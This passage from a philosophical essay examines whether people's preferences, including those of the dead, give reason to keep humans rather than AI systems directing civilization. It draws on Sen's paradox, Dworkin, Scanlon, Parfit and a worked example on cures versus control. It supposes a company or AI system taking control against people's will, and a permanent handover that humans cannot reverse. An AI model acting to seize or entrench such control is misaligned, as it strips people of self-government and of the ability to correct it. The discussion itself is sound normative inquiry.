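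Nobody seems to have run a survey like the *Exxon Valdez* one to find out how much citizens would pay to avoid human extinction. The nearest figure is Coleman and colleagues' median of 11 percent of global income. Their survey wasn't designed to follow the NOAA panel's rules, and it doesn't meet the most important of them. Participants were dividing the world's income, so they didn't have to think about a tax bill, and they considered extinction without any competing issues.

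A better survey would still face the problem seen with the birds, that people offer about the same amount whatever the size of the benefit. Suppose that 100 million households would each pay $30 for refuges, whether the refuges lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand or by one in a hundred thousand. The $3 billion total would value humanity's survival at $3 trillion in the first case and $300 trillion in the second, so a government couldn't use the answers to work out what a given reduction in risk is worth.

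They might still show roughly how much people want to spend on the cause, and officials could then buy as much safety as the money allowed. But researchers would have to ask about the whole cause at once. Someone who would pay $30 to guard against each of asteroids, pandemics and AI, when asked about them separately, may not be willing to pay $90 for all three together.

Human self-government has no obvious counterpart to the number of birds, and people who want it may reasonably care only about whether humanity has it. But its loss can vary in length. Researchers could ask some people what they would give up to stop AI systems from directing civilization for ten years, and ask others the same about a hundred years or forever. If the answers were all alike, people would probably be expressing approval of human control, and researchers would learn little about how strongly they want it to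 last. That would be a serious problem for the welfare version, which depends on how much people care. It would matter less for the respect version, because a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to ask what people would pay or what they would accept. Humans direct civilization now, so by the reasoning that Alaska's team applied to the Sound, the right question is what people would accept to give that up. Many would probably refuse any sum, and it isn't clear how to add a refusal to a total. (The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to put a price on convictions of this kind at all.)

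Asking what people would pay avoids those refusals, but it gives more weight to the rich, since people with higher incomes were willing to pay more to protect the Sound. It gives no weight to Edith, because researchers can interview only living people. Using the median would stop a few rich people from dominating the result, but it would hide how much more the campaigner cares than the spectator.

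## Lady Chatterley's Lover and preferences about other people's lives

The families who said they would pay to protect Prince William Sound were asking almost no one to live differently, but many people also have wishes about how strangers should live. In 1960 British prosecutors tried Penguin Books for publishing D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and their barrister asked the jurors whether they would want their wives or servants to read it. The jury acquitted the publisher, but some jurors may well have wished that others would not read the book, and that wish would have been as sincere as any wish about Alaska.

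A preference is nosy if it is about something that seems to be someone else's decision. The wish that people in 2300 govern themselves may be nosy too, since those people might prefer not to. If nosy preferences shouldn't count, the individualist needs a way to exclude them without excluding concern for humanity.

### Two readers and one book

Ten years after the trial, the economist Amartya Sen used the novel in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) to show that counting such preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. Two men, one prudish and one lewd, have a single copy of the book. Either the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or neither does. They rank these three outcomes as follows.

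| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would rather the prude had to.

Sen applies two principles to this case:

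- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have at least one private matter that is theirs to decide. If two outcomes differ only in whether the prude reads the book, his preference settles which is better, and likewise for the lewd man.
- **The Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. (The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

The ranking then goes in a circle.

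1. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's business, and he would rather not read it. So it is better that nobody reads it than that the prude does.
2. Whether the lewd man reads it or nobody does is the lewd man's business, and he wants to. So it is better that the lewd man reads it than that nobody does.
3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. So, by the Pareto principle, it is better that the prude reads it than that the lewd man does.

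Whichever outcome we choose, another is better according to one of the principles. More generally, Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can satisfy both principles for every possible set of preferences. The liberty in question is very modest. Sen had in mind choices such as whether to have pink walls or sleep on one's belly, which should be up to the individual even if most people object.

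The Pareto principle is about the weakest way to count preferences, because it applies only when nobody disagrees. A theorist who adds up all preferences must accept it, and so must rank the prude's reading the book above the lewd man's reading it. But if each man did as he liked about his own reading, the lewd man would read the book. Adding up all preferences avoids the circle only by giving up minimal liberty. The theorem doesn't show which principle we should give up, but it does show that nosy preferences can create this conflict even when everyone shares them, and that we can't count everything people want while always leaving private matters to the people concerned.

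List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that a version of Sen's paradox also arises for Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Pettit thinks people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, which is close to the account of domination that Bales considers.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people should be able to trade their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agreed not to, and both would get an outcome they preferred. Sen objected that the lewd man could hardly check that the prude was reading, and that either man might refuse the bargain because he believed in minding his own business. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends Gibbard's solution, answering that the difficulty of checking is a practical matter and doesn't make the trade undesirable. Chang also argues that a man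 who refuses on principle doesn't prefer the trade, so the two men no longer agree and the Pareto principle doesn't apply.

This seems right for two neighbours, but it depends on both consenting. Edith can't bargain with people in 2300, and if they disagree with her, they have no reason to accept her terms.

### Sarah's admirers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude preferences about other people's lives altogether. As Chang explains, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a law school excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour this because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Kindly preferences can be external too. Someone may be glad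 when black people succeed but gladder when white people do, and Dworkin would exclude this preference too.

Dworkin's reason was equality. Adding up preferences appeals to people because it counts everyone's wishes equally. But if external preferences count too, your chance of getting what you want depends partly on how much other people like you or respect your way of life. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin gives the example of Sarah, whose many admirers want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. A utilitarian who satisfies their wish gives Sarah's preferences double weight, although utilitarians are supposed to weigh everyone's preferences equally.

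This differs from the multiple counting that worries economists. Ann's friends only wanted her to recover, whereas Sarah's admirers want a different rule for counting. So does a Nazi who wants Aryans' preferences to count for more than Jews'. Utilitarians must think the Nazi's theory of justice false, and Dworkin argued that they can't consistently be neutral about putting it into effect.

*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If officials counted the Nazi's preference with everyone else's and it prevailed, it would prevail on utilitarian grounds, not on the grounds the Nazi claims for it. Chang also thinks a utilitarian can reject a political theory and still count its supporters' preferences. But he finds this awkward, because utilitarians would then sacrifice some people's interests to a theory they think is false, only because it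 is popular.

H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences itself treats people unequally, since it undercounts those who have them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" doesn't settle the question, because it fits only if we have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

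Unlike Sarah's admirers, most people who want humans to direct civilization aren't asking for anyone's preferences to count double. Dworkin's worry could still apply in two ways. People who would rather leave decisions to AI systems might lose out because their neighbours dislike that way of life. And if AI systems have interests, wanting humans in charge just because they are human seems somewhat like being happier when white people succeed.

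### Laundering preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls the general strategy of excluding certain kinds of preference before adding up what people want "laundering preferences". His essay on it first appeared in 1986 and became a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995). Chang reports that Goodin thinks the reasons for excluding a preference can come from our decision to add preferences up. If we count people's preferences because everybody matters, we have a reason not to count the preference that some people should not matter.

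The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend a narrower filter, which excludes only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Harsanyi thought our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Chang notes that Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

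R. M. Hare, the most prominent utilitarian philosopher of the period, saw no need for filters. He conceded that, in theory, a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews would prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. But he argued that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that our moral intuitions are a poor guide to fantastic cases because they developed to deal with ordinary life. Chang replies that the desire need not be fantastically strong if enough people share it. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Racist preferences might tip the balance when officials decide whether to segregate a school, and xenophobic ones when they decide whom to let into the country. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the United States Supreme Court faced a real case of this kind. A Florida court had taken a child away from her divorced white mother because the mother had married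 a black man and other people's prejudice might hurt the child. The Supreme Court accepted that the prejudice existed but held that the law could not give effect to it.

Chang's view is close to Dworkin's, with two important differences. Chang would let external preferences count when everyone agrees, as in the trade between the two readers. He would also count personal preferences that people have for moral reasons. Dworkin excluded such preferences, which seems to imply that officials should ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and even discourage them from doing it.

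A more radical objection is that nosy preferences aren't a separate kind. *Are all preferences nosy?* (2000) argues that the case for excluding them must appeal partly to the consequences of acting on them, and that every other preference then shares some of the features people object to. My liking for cheap coffee affects how a grower in Ethiopia lives, perhaps more than the prude's disapproval affects the lewd man. This is a good reason to doubt that we can identify nosy preferences by their effects alone. But we can still distinguish wanting coffee, which happens to affect the grower, from wanting the grower to live in a certain way. The objection does show that we need an account of what people are entitled to decide, and a list of their preferences can't supply one.

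### Why a total ban goes too far

Most external preferences duplicate somebody else's personal ones. If officials ignored a free person's wish that slaves be free, they would still have to count the slaves' own wish for freedom. So excluding external preferences often makes little difference to the result, and may make it fairer.

The wish that humanity direct itself is an exception. In the comfortable future, almost the only personal preference that goes unmet is each individual's wish for a say of their own. Having a say is worth something. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, observes that someone with no part in deciding whether to protect an environment he cherishes is poorer than someone who has an important part in the decision. But few people have an important part in steering civilization even now, so the lack of a personal say explains little of the loss.

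A ban on external preferences would therefore defeat the proposal, even if the individualist could prove that frustrating them makes people worse off. Overvold and Barrett excluded many of the same wishes because they doubted that fulfilling them would benefit the person who has them. Dworkin excludes external preferences because he thinks it would be unfair to let them influence what happens to others. The two arguments are independent, and the individualist has to answer both.

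Even someone who excludes only malicious wishes has to accept that an outcome can be bad for a person without being worse in any way that counts. An individualist can accept this, since every loss that does count is still somebody's loss, but can no longer claim to count everything that makes people's lives go better or worse.

### Four filters and three wishes

Dworkin's later division of preferences suggests another possible filter. He divides them into three kinds:

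- **Personal preferences** are about one's own experiences or situation.
- **Political preferences** are about how the community should distribute its goods, resources and opportunities to others.
- **Impersonal preferences** are about things other than anyone's life or situation, such as the advance of science or the survival of beautiful places one will never see.

A filter could include impersonal preferences but exclude wishes about how other people live or what they get. The table shows how this filter and three others treat three wishes people may have about the future.

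| Filter | That humanity survive | That humans keep control over AI | That later people live as we do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all external preferences | Excluded, apart from one's own survival | Excluded, apart from each person's wish for a say | Excluded |
| Exclude only antisocial preferences | Counts | Counts, unless the motive is malice | Counts, unless the motive is malice |
| Exclude preferences about what others have a right to decide | Counts, but not against people's choices about having children | Counts against a takeover, but perhaps not against later people's own decision | Excluded |
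| Exclude external preferences except impersonal ones | Probably counts | Probably excluded | Excluded, except for wishes about things such as buildings |

Excluding only antisocial preferences still leaves some that should not count. A grandfather may want his descendants to keep his religion and marry within it because he loves them and fears for their souls. His preference is not malicious, but whom they marry is still their decision.

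The wish for humanity's survival fares fairly well under the impersonal filter, because someone can want humanity to last without wanting any particular person to live in a certain way. An individualist can count this wish without becoming a holist, much as an economist can count what people would pay for a canyon without thinking that canyons have interests. The wish for human control over AI is harder to fit in because it is about who holds power, so it looks like a political preference, although Dworkin allows that some preferences are hard to classify. But it would be odd to count someone's hope that physics will advance and ignore her hope that people will remain free to govern themselves.

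The filter based on rights does best. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) illustrate it with a man who would rather not read a book but wants even more strongly that a woman not read it. His second wish is stronger, but it need not matter more morally, because what she reads is hers to decide. On this view, the strength of a wish matters only after we have asked whose decision it is. Their introduction also mentions the economist James Mirrlees's suggestion that we might ignore the man's unhappiness if he could simply decide not to be unhappy. That works better for fussiness than for convictions, which people can't drop at will.

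If a company or an AI system took control of civilization against people's will, nobody could dismiss people's objections as nosy, because how they are governed is their business. Objections from outside the company's country would count too, since the takeover would affect everyone. But this defence relies on the objections of living people, and it doesn't yet show that anyone's wishes should count against those of people born later.

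### The earth belongs to the living

Suppose that most people in 2200 want to hand civilization over to AI systems permanently, and that most people who died in the previous century wanted humans to stay in charge. Should the wishes of the dead count against the handover?

In September 1789, a few months after Franklin had made his plans for Boston and Philadelphia, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. He thought every law and constitution should expire after that, because a majority of the living could no longer be said to have agreed to it. This limit is far stricter than those courts place on private gifts.

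Madison replied the following February that the dead leave improvements as well as laws, and that people who enjoy the improvements may owe something in return. For example, a generation that borrows money to win its independence can fairly leave some of the debt to those who will be born free. This gives Edith a better claim than a spectator has, because she spent forty years working for freedoms that later people enjoy. But it is hard to see why her work should oblige them to do as she wished in every other matter.

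Jefferson's principle also limits what the living may do. Usufruct is the right to use property without destroying it or using it up, so that the next holder gets it intact. The people of 2200 may ignore their ancestors, but if they hand over control for good, they also decide for everyone born after them, and Jefferson thought the dead had no right to bind the living.

They might answer that their grandchildren could always vote to take control back. Jefferson rejected a similar argument, that later majorities can repeal laws, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could prevent a majority from getting its way. The obstacle is greater in the comfortable future, because even a united parliament may have no real power to end AI rule.

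### Cheap favours for the dead

Chen (2022), in *What we owe the past*, is more sympathetic to the dead. He imagines a conservationist who leaves a trust fund for saving rainforests. In 2100 the grandchildren spend the money on exterminating nearly every species and covering the earth with the six cutest, including pandas and axolotls. Chen expects readers to feel that this betrays the conservationist. He adds that people in the past were about as intelligent as we are, and that only about 7 percent of everyone who has ever lived is alive now.

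The example is persuasive partly for reasons unrelated to the conservationist's wishes. The grandchildren misuse money meant for something else and wipe out most of the planet's species. If he had left a letter asking his family never to allow divorce, most readers would feel that the grandchildren could ignore it. Appealing to the number of the dead doesn't help the argument either, because very many of them wanted later people to follow religious and sexual rules that most of us would refuse to live by.

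Chen's own practice is more modest. At seventeen he was confirmed as a Catholic, which committed him to going to Mass every Sunday. Ten years later he had doubts but still went nearly every week, partly out of respect for his younger self. He doesn't think such obligations are unlimited, and recommends looking for ways to honour the past that require only a small sacrifice. This is sensible advice, but Chen was keeping his own commitment, and he could have given it up. A person in 2200 never made Edith's commitment, and giving up something she values to honour it may not be a small sacrifice.

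Chen's essay also suggests a kind of trade across time. If we honour the wishes of the dead, perhaps later people will honour ours, although the generations can't make an agreement with each other. This would resemble the bargain Gibbard proposed for the two readers. But both readers preferred their trade, and somebody who wants neither to obey the dead nor to bind the unborn has no reason to join this one. It is also far from certain that later people would follow our example.

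### Keeping the choice open

Edith's claim on later people depends on what she wanted. She may have wanted them to direct civilization whether or not they want to. That wish is nosy in the same way as the grandfather's wish about marriage, and later people who disagree may set it aside. Or she may have wanted them to be able to direct civilization, which is more like wanting the lewd man to be free to read the book. That wish doesn't concern how anyone uses the freedom, so it passes the rights filter.

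This still leaves grounds for complaint about the comfortable future, because the people there have no realistic way to regain control. If they could regain it and chose not to, a wish of the second kind would not be frustrated. An individualist who accepts the rights filter therefore has to treat a reversible handover very differently from a permanent one. That seems right, and it also explains why Edith's claim is stronger than that of the colonial official, whose wish could come true only if other people had no choice about who ruled them.

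Even so, keeping the choice open may take a lot of work. People who never run anything lose the knowledge of how to do it, so each generation might have to train administrators it didn't need and keep AI systems less powerful than they could be. Later people could fairly ask why they should do this to satisfy somebody who died in 1950. The best answer is that they owe it to people born after them, who may want the choice. But they would have the same duty even if Edith had never wanted anything of the kind.

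## A broadcast, an injured worker and the sum of many small claims

A wish can be proper and still be too slight to weigh against something serious, however many people share it. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match won't finish for an hour, and Jones's injury will get no worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him now, no matter how many people are watching.

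In the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) could imagine some Harvard philosophers stopping the broadcast at once but doubted that the example appealed to a common conviction. People who side with Scanlon usually point out that no one person suffers the viewers' combined loss. If a hundred million people are watching, together they will miss more than 2,800 years of football, but none of them will miss more than fifteen minutes.

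The same is true of mild wishes about humanity's fate. If the comfortable future frustrates a faint wish in each of eight billion people, the total loss may be enormous, but no person is much worse off. This is awkward for individualists, who ask which aristocrat was harmed when the aristocracy declined. They can consistently answer that every part of the total is somebody's loss. But then the outcome is very bad only because we have added together small losses to different people, and many people think we sometimes shouldn't do that.

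Adding up people's weak preferences causes no trouble if everyone would fare equally well whether humans or AI systems directed civilization. Even a faint wish could then decide which outcome was better. The difficulty begins when keeping humans in charge would leave some people much worse off.

### Three rules

Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of claims. A person has a claim when their well-being is at stake, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) distinguishes three views about what to do when claims compete.

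1. Full aggregation: add up the strengths of the claims on each side and satisfy the side with the larger sum. If *n* people each have a claim of strength *s*, their side scores *n* × *s*.
2. No aggregation: satisfy the strongest single claim, however many weaker claims compete with it.
3. Limited aggregation: ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, then add up the rest and satisfy the side with the larger sum.

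Suppose a health service can either save one young adult's life or prevent some number of people from becoming paraplegic. On the first and third rules, enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the death. If the alternative is instead to prevent mild headaches that last a day, enough headaches outweigh the death only on the first rule. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, about both choices. About 64 percent gave answers that fit limited aggregation, 31 percent put the life first in both cases, and about 5 percent thought that enough headaches could outweigh the death. Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in the subject were probably overrepresented.

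Limited aggregation needs a test for which claims are "irrelevant", or too weak to count against a stronger one. Voorhoeve asks us to imagine having the weaker claim and caring as much about ourselves, and as little about strangers, as morality permits. Our claim is relevant if we may then put it ahead of the strongest competing one. For example, a man may spend his own money to avoid becoming paraplegic even if he could have used it to save a stranger's life, though saving the stranger would be admirable. But he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. If *k* is the most weight people may give their own interests relative to a stranger's, a claim of strength *s* is relevant to a competing claim of strength *S* only if *k* × *s* is at least *S*.

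The spectator's wish probably fails this test when lives are at stake. It would be hard to sympathize with someone who let a stranger die so that humans rather than AI systems would direct civilization after her own death. The campaigner has a better case, since few people would say she had to abandon her life's work to save one stranger.

### What is wrong with each rule

Full aggregation implies that Jones should wait if enough people are watching. Chappell and Meissner (2023) defend it in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, partly with Parfit's suggestion that we put Jones first because he is so much worse off than the viewers, not because we refuse to add up the viewers' claims. Extra weight for the worse off could protect him against a billion viewers, but not against every number. Chappell and Meissner think we shouldn't trust our intuitions about larger numbers, because people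 can't really grasp them. The shoppers who offered as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 had the same trouble.

Chappell and Meissner also use Parfit's argument about repeated choices. Suppose we always choose to give one person another year of life rather than give everyone else another minute. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, making this choice once for each person gives everyone an extra year, while choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone two. Chappell and Meissner infer that the minutes are worth more even in a single choice, because the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others. But opponents of adding up small claims can accept the result about repeated choices and reject the inference. After a million choices, each person has lost a whole year, which is a serious loss. After one choice, nobody has lost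 more than a minute. Humanity can give up control permanently only once, so the single case matters more here.

People who refuse to add at all have to say that one death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, asks whether anyone can seriously believe that it would be worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to suffer severe mutilation. If not, some number of mutilations is worse than a death, and a chain of trades can begin:

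1. One death is better than a large number of mutilations.
2. That number of mutilations is better than a larger number of slightly less serious injuries.
3. The trades continue, with larger numbers and lesser injuries, down to broken ankles and then mild sprains.
4. That number of mild sprains is better than some vast number of mild headaches.

"Better than" seems to be transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It follows that one death is better than some vast number of headaches. Someone who refuses to add up harms can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting one of the comparisons in the chain, each of which is between harms that are fairly close in severity.

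Norcross also thinks that ordinary practice favours adding up small claims. We raise speed limits for the convenience of many drivers, knowing that a few more people will die. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. And it seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day, so one death is better than five million headaches. The weak point is that people who run a small risk to avoid a headache each get something in return, whereas a person who dies so that others avoid headaches gets nothing.

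Defenders of limited aggregation accept every link in the first chain, because neighbouring harms are relevant to each other, but they deny the conclusion. Tomlin thinks they can do so if their view is about whom we ought to save, since we shouldn't expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. It is much harder to deny that "better than" is transitive, although the philosopher Larry Temkin has been willing to consider it. Individualists who use the welfare version can't use the defence Tomlin describes, because they want to explain why one *outcome* is worse than another.

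Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. If we can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, we should save the ten. Adding ten people facing mild impairment to each side should change nothing. But if we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, the mild claims count only on the dying person's side, so the addition could reverse our choice.

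We could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. Then adding a dying person to a large group with mild impairments would make all the mild claims irrelevant, which could be a reason to save the other group. Tomlin rejects both interpretations. Decisions about AI would involve mixed groups like this, since handing over control might save some people's lives and only bring others better films. Limited aggregation still has defenders, including Mann in the doctoral thesis *The Relevance View* (2026).

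### Forty million patients and eight billion wishes

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose AI systems can develop certain cures only if humans permanently give up control of civilization. The cures would save 40 million people and give each of them 20 more healthy years, or 800 million in all. But giving up control would frustrate eight billion people's wish that humanity direct itself. We can express each person's loss as the amount of healthy life that would matter as much to them.

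On full aggregation, the break-even loss is the total gain divided by the number of people who lose:

800 million years ÷ 8 billion people = 0.1 years, or about 36.5 days each.

If each person loses more than that over a lifetime from the frustrated wish, we should keep control and let the 40 million die. If each loses less, we should accept the cures. This assumes all eight billion people want humans in charge. If 80 percent did and 10 percent wanted just as strongly for AI systems to be in charge, the net number in favor of human control would be 5.6 billion and the break-even loss would rise to 52 days.

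The number of people who count makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that, as von Kriegstein's view suggests, a wish counts only if the person has done something about it. If one person in a hundred has, each would have to lose the equivalent of 10 healthy years. If one in a thousand has, each would have to lose 100, which is more than almost anyone has left.

Counting the dead pushes the figure the other way. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom about 109 billion had died. An older method, described in Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, gives a total of 93 billion. The largest uncertainty is about birth rates before modern records. The Bureau assumes 80 births a year per thousand people for most of prehistory, which implies an average lifespan of about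 10 to 12 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a recalculation on a personal website, finds no well-documented population whose life expectancy stayed that low for long. It assumes about 24 years for farming societies and arrives at 66 billion births, with a likely range of 55 to 82 billion.

| Whose losses count | Number of people | Break-even loss per person |
|---|---|---|
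| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 36.5 days |
| One living person in a hundred | 80 million | 10 years |
| One living person in a thousand | 8 million | 100 years |
| Everyone ever born, Random Lives | 66 billion | 4.4 days |
| Everyone ever born, Population Reference Bureau | 117 billion | 2.5 days |
| The living, plus 109 billion dead at a tenth of the weight | Equivalent to 18.9 billion | 15 days |

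If we count all the dead, a wish worth no more to each person than a long weekend could justify letting 40 million people die. But most of the dead can't have had the wish. Perhaps half of all children once died before the age of five, and if the Bureau is right about birth rates, many of the extra billions of people in its estimate died very young. On the lower estimate, half of all the people who have ever lived were born before about 1121. Many adults of that time presumably hoped that God would direct human affairs, and few can have wondered whether humanity would direct them itself.

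An analyst might also discount losses that come later. If the cures and the loss of control come at the same time, discounting both at the same rate leaves the break-even loss unchanged. If the cures come now and humans lose control in fifty years, a discount of 2 percent a year raises the break-even loss to about 98 days. But a preference theorist has little reason to discount a loss just because it comes later. As with Priam and Troy, the weight of the loss depends on how much people cared about the distant future.

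None of these adjustments matters if we refuse to aggregate claims. The patients then win, because each stands to lose 20 years, unless someone on the other side stands to lose more. That exception is alarming, because if failing were as bad for one campaigner as losing 21 healthy years, her claim would be the strongest and we would have to let all 40 million patients die for her sake.

Under limited aggregation, a tiny change in the size of each loss can reverse the verdict. Suppose people may give their own interests up to fifty times as much weight as a stranger's. A loss then has to be at least a fiftieth of 20 years, or 146 days, to be relevant to a patient's claim. If each of the eight billion loses 145 days, none of their claims count and the patients win, but if each loses 146 days, all of their claims count and outweigh the patients' by four to one. Voorhoeve's test gives a reason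 for having a threshold, but it is hard to believe that one more day should make so much difference. Adding the claims of the 109 billion dead wouldn't help below the threshold, because irrelevant claims don't count however many there are.

### A majority's dislike

Adding up many small claims can also count against people who have harmed nobody. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes a racial minority whose presence is neutral or mildly beneficial, apart from its effect on other citizens' feelings. Those citizens are so prejudiced that seeing the minority, or even knowing it is there, makes them very uncomfortable. If the minority is small and attempts to change people's minds are likely to fail, a utilitarian calculation may favour removing it.

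Williams's majority suffers severely, but if all gains and losses are added up, however small, a mild dislike could justify expelling the minority if enough people shared it. If expulsion harmed each of 100,000 people as much as losing five healthy years, it would be outweighed if each member of a majority of 500 million gained the equivalent of nine healthy hours over a lifetime. Preference theorists have a bigger problem than Williams's utilitarian, because they would also count the preferences of people who wanted the minority gone but never felt discomfort about it.

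Williams thinks a utilitarian has good reason to ignore such feelings altogether, because they are irrational by utilitarian standards and a rational utilitarian who had them would try to discount them. But excluding feelings on this ground could also exclude distress about human disempowerment. A utilitarian who counts only people's ordinary interests sees nothing wrong with the comfortable future, so they would have to call that distress irrational too. Williams also warns against excluding every project that refers to other people's happiness or interests. That would leave out a hatred of injustice or cruelty, and the resulting utilitarianism would be "absurdly superficial and shallow".

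A filter based on rights would protect the minority without excluding so much, since where its members live isn't for their neighbours to decide. But it would not help Jones, because wanting to watch football isn't nosy. Limited aggregation alone might not protect the minority, because the discomfort of Williams's majority may be severe enough to be relevant. An individualist who wants to protect both Jones and the minority needs one rule about which wishes count and another about when to add them up.

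### Copies and very strong preferences

Future populations may include many more minds than the eight billion in the example. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss conscious AI systems that would count morally. Owners could copy such minds as quickly as they could build or buy hardware, and might run them thousands of times faster than a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources.

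Preference theories allow two unusual ways of making such beings. Designers could give digital minds desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Or they could try to give them superhumanly strong desires, though it is less clear what this would mean. The standard mathematical treatment of preferences compares how strongly one being wants different things, but not how strongly different beings want them. We could give every being's preferences equal total weight, but then a thermostat, if it has preferences at all, might get as much weight as a person.

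Numbers alone could overturn the earlier calculation. Suppose each of eight billion people would lose the equivalent of 36.5 healthy days if AI systems took charge. A trillion digital minds that wanted AI systems in charge would outweigh them if each mind's wish were worth nine healthy hours. But someone with enough hardware could also make a trillion minds that wanted humans in charge. The answer would then depend on who made the most minds, which is a poor way to judge whether something of value is lost.

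The respect version has a fairly natural remedy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could make exact copies of themselves, a constitution might require them to share their voting power with the copies. Something similar could apply to digital minds. The welfare version has no such remedy, because a digital mind's loss is as real as anyone else's, regardless of how its owner came to make it. Limited aggregation would exclude a trillion faint wishes when they conflict with people's serious claims. But a single being with an enormously strong claim could make everybody else's claims irrelevant, and if we refused to aggregate, it would win every conflict.

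Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. This would produce nearly as much total welfare as giving the digital minds everything, and people could still be far richer than they are today, because even a tiny share of the total would be large. The compromise does much less for someone who wants humanity to direct civilization, because a rich minority that controls a ten-thousandth of everything would no longer be in charge.

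### Wanting something badly

All these calculations assume that the more strongly people want something, the stronger their claim to it. Scanlon had questioned this in *Preference and urgency* (1975), long before he wrote about the transmitter room. Someone might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. It doesn't follow that his claim to other people's help with the monument is as strong as his claim to their help in getting enough to eat would be. Scanlon calls a standard for comparing claims subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. We seem to use an objective standard, though Scanlon admits that the reasons for this appear inconclusive and possibly circular.

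If Scanlon is right, even someone who would give up a year of life to keep humans in charge may have a weaker claim than a patient who needs a cure. Wanting people in 2300 to govern themselves looks more like wanting a monument than like needing food. Scanlon's distinction between strong preferences and urgent claims also helps with digital minds, because designing a mind to be desperate for somebody to press a red button doesn't give it an urgent claim to have the button pressed.

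The preference-satisfaction theory appealed to individualists partly because it didn't require anyone to decide whether self-government belongs on a list of goods. An objective standard of urgency requires a very similar decision, because if having humans in charge is urgent, the reason will be something about self-government and not just that people want it.

Urgency also concerns what people owe one another, so it bears more directly on the respect version than on the welfare version. The man without his monument may be worse off even if nobody had to help him build it. Someone with a weak claim to help can also have a strong claim against interference. The man's neighbours needn't pay for the monument, but they aren't entitled to pull it down to get a better view. Similarly, people who want humans to stay in charge may not be entitled to demand that 40 million patients die for it, but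 they may still have a strong objection to a company that takes control without asking them and offers no cures in return.

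## A generation that agrees to be the last

However we add up people's wishes, a wish that nobody has adds nothing to the total. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) begins with a case in which perhaps nobody wishes for humanity to continue. Suppose we find a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. When the last of these people dies, human history ends. Parfit asks whether that would be bad, and whether they would have acted wrongly.

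Scheffler expected people in an infertile world to despair, but the people in this case choose to be the last generation. If none of them minds, a holist can still say that something is lost, but an individualist who counts only the preferences of the living has no basis for saying so.

Their choice alone doesn't show that nobody minds humanity ending. Each of them might want a long life and hope that enough other people would go on having children, in which case their choices would frustrate a wish they all shared. They would also have a thousand years in which to regret the choice, and someone who agreed at thirty may long for grandchildren at six hundred. So suppose that they talk it over without anyone misleading them, that they are all content for humanity to end with them, and that none of them ever changes their mind.

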